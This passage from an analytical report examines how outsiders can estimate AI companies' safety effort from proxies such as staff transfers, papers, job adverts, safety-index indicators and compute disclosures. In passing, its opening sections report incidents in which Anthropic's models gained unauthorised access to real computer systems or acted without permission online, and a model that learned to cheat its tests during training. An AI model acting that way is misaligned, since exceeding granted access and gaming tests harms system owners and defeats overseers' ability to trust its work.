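Anthropic disclosed its staff transfer on August 31, 2026, in a post about two sets of incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems or acted without permission on the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the transfer had begun months earlier, as part of a company-wide effort to strengthen defences that the security team started directing in early April. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved temporarily from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict conditions before its members could return, and most teams had met them by early summer.

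The date of the disclosure misled at least one outlet. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company "is seconding 150 product engineers to focus primarily on security". A timeline built from that article would add 150 people in September, by which time most had probably returned to their old jobs. The article also left out reliability and privacy, which made all 150 sound like security staff.

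The 150 engineers transferred outnumber the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic in March, but they moved only temporarily. If each spent three months on the new work, the total was about 38 person-years.

How much of that was safety effort depends on what the engineers did. Anthropic lists several results, including fewer accounts with standing access to the files that contain its models, and computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default. Both changes make it harder to steal a dangerous model, and the second also makes it harder for a model to reach outside systems without permission. Both should count under a definition that includes keeping dangerous systems contained, though Delaney and colleagues would have excluded protection against theft.

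Reliability work mostly keeps a service running and privacy work protects customers' data, so neither usually makes a model less dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say how many engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy respectively, so the safety portion could be most of the 38 person-years or a small part of them. With an equal three-way split, the security portion would be about 13. The security effort also took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. If that interrupted some safety research, the net gain was even smaller.

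Other measures in the same post are clearer examples of safety effort, and no proxy would have detected them. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a major model after finding that it was learning to cheat its tests. In April, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and asked the people who built them to test and repair them, flagging more than 10% of the tasks during the freeze.

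Discarding three days of training gives up computing power for safety. Asking the people who build training tasks to repair them is the kind of embedded safety work Anthropic claimed when it disputed Glass.ai's count. The post gives this claim some support because it describes specific work by people outside the safety teams. It doesn't give the number of people involved or the time they spent, so readers can't add them to a headcount. Anthropic also wrote the post itself, when it had good reason to show that it took the incidents seriously.

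### Published research and staffing in safety ratings

Published ratings grade companies on some of these proxies. The best-known is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Its indicator on technical safety research covers whether companies publish work relevant to extreme risks, such as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. The index takes most of this evidence from AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that tracked companies' safety work.

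AI Lab Watch was last updated in September 2025, so the Future of Life Institute added later research and research from companies the tracker had never covered. These additions fill obvious gaps, but they also mean that different people collected the older and newer papers. If one group searched more thoroughly than the other, a company's publication rate could seem to change when it hadn't.

The research indicator has limited influence on a company's grade. It is one of four indicators in the existential safety domain, and the overall score is the average of six domains. If a reviewer weighted the four indicators equally, research would make up about 4% of the overall score. A company that went from an F to an A on research alone would gain 0.17 points on a scale that runs to 4.3, less than half the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in the July 2026 edition. Reviewers choose their own weights,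 so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

The Future of Life Institute doesn't use the size of a company's safety staff as an indicator, although reviewers can see companies' answers to a survey question about it. Staff size still affected the judgement of xAI, where the institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and recommended building a substantial one. xAI had reported four safety staff a year earlier but didn't answer the survey in 2026, so an outsider can't tell whether the team had disappeared, grown or stayed at four. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it.

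The index credits companies for responding to the survey, and it counts OpenAI and Anthropic as having responded even though neither gave the size of its safety teams. A company that wants a good grade therefore has a reason to return the survey but little reason to disclose its team sizes.

The index also can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. For example, Anthropic's spring transfer was well under way when the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, but the public didn't hear of it for nearly three more months.

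### Raising a proxy without doing more safety work

A company can change most of these numbers without doing more safety work, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had accelerated its sharing of safety research in progress, partly through an alignment blog launched in December 2025. Other researchers benefit from seeing this work sooner, but a count that includes the blog will rise from that month even if OpenAI has the same number of people doing the same research. An analyst comparing 2025 with 2026 would have to leave the blog out of both years or start a new series.

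Companies can lengthen their lists of teams just as easily. OpenAI's list grew from seven entries in December 2025 to eight in July 2026 with the addition of Preparedness, which had existed for years.

Collaboration can raise a company's paper count with little work per paper. Shah and Farquhar write that their team advised more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years. Advising takes effort and probably helps the field, but if an analyst counts every paper with an author from the company, a few meetings can add a whole paper to the count. Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors would limit this effect.

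Safety's share can also rise because the rest of the company becomes less visible. Publishing fewer capabilities papers would raise safety's share of publications, and moving sales staff into a separate subsidiary would raise its share of staff and job openings.

The number of adverts depends partly on how a company writes them. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) invited applications for several roles at Google DeepMind through one link for the United States and another for Britain, and described the job simply as "member of technical staff". Someone counting adverts would probably record two openings and might not recognise either as safety. If a company advertised five such roles separately in each of two cities, with "safety" in every title, the same person would count ten safety openings.

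Profiles are harder for a company to manipulate because employees write their own, but the company could still rename a fraud team "AI safety" or give safety titles to engineers whose duties stay the same. It could similarly inflate a figure for the computing power it uses for safety, without adding any chips, by counting monitoring that it needs anyway to stop customers from breaking its rules.

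Comparing several proxies makes it easier to notice when one rises for reasons other than added staff. If a company's safety papers double while the number of distinct authors stays the same, the most likely explanations are faster publication, heavier use of AI agents or smaller papers. If safety job titles double but nobody joins or changes teams, the company has probably renamed existing jobs. These comparisons require the names behind the counts, which most published estimates don't provide.

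### Which promises outsiders can check

How well outsiders can check a promise depends on whether it concerns something that leaves a public trace.

Promises about staff numbers are easier to confirm than to disprove. Suppose a company promises to employ 200 safety staff. If outsiders verify 210, the company has kept its word. If they find 119, it may have broken the promise, or the other 81 may have no public profile. A promised share of staff is harder to confirm, because outsiders also need a reliable count of all staff.

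Promises to publish a particular document are the easiest to check. In its August post, Anthropic promised to share more of its analysis of the incidents in the coming weeks and said it planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Anyone can see whether those documents appear. A general promise to publish safety research is harder to check because outsiders don't know what remains unpublished.

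Money is easier to trace when it goes to someone outside the company. OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has initially committed $25 billion to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". According to the Future of Life Institute's survey, the foundation promised in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion of this within 12 months, with AI resilience as a core focus. Grant recipients can confirm what they received, so outsiders should be able to check much of the total. They can't check whether safety received its promised portion, because OpenAI's survey answer doesn't specify an amount for it. No outside recipient can confirm what a company spends on its own safety teams.

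Computing power is the hardest input to check, because a company can run safety experiments and product training on the same chips, and outsiders can't see either activity. OpenAI's 20% pledge was hard to check for this reason.

### Figures that would calibrate the proxies

A company could make outside estimates much more useful by disclosing one or two figures for each kind of promise, without opening its accounts.

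| Input | Minimum disclosure | What outsiders could then work out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Full-time-equivalent safety staff and total staff on the same date, by function | What fraction of safety staff a profile search finds |
| Hiring | Safety hires and departures over a year | How many hires a typical number of openings leads to |
| Publications | The fractions of finished safety studies and other studies that the company released | How far a safety share of papers overstates or understates effort |
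| Money | Annual safety spending, with the activities included | Whether spending kept pace with the company's growth |
| Computing power | Safety use and total use over the same period, in the same unit | Whether the company kept a promised percentage |

A company's disclosed safety headcount would also help outsiders estimate its headcount in later years. If Anthropic said it had 300 safety staff in March 2026 under Glass.ai's definition, Glass.ai's count of 119 would be about 40% of the total. If the same search found 160 people a year later, outsiders could estimate that Anthropic had about 400. A second disclosure would test whether the search still found the same fraction, which could easily fall if more staff took generic titles.

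Analysts need only the ratio of a company's two publication rates to correct its published safety share, so the company could protect its secrets by disclosing just that ratio.

Of these companies, Anthropic has come closest to the disclosure on computing power, by stating that it uses 6% to 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring. To make this figure usable, it would have to say which period and which computing the percentages cover, and add the computing that its safety researchers use. The definition of safety would matter as much as the number, because a company could raise its percentage just by starting to count all its security scanning as safety.

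Staff numbers would be the easiest to disclose, since the Future of Life Institute already asks for them in its survey. An auditor with access to payroll records could verify the answers, perhaps as part of the audits that Illinois will require from 2028.
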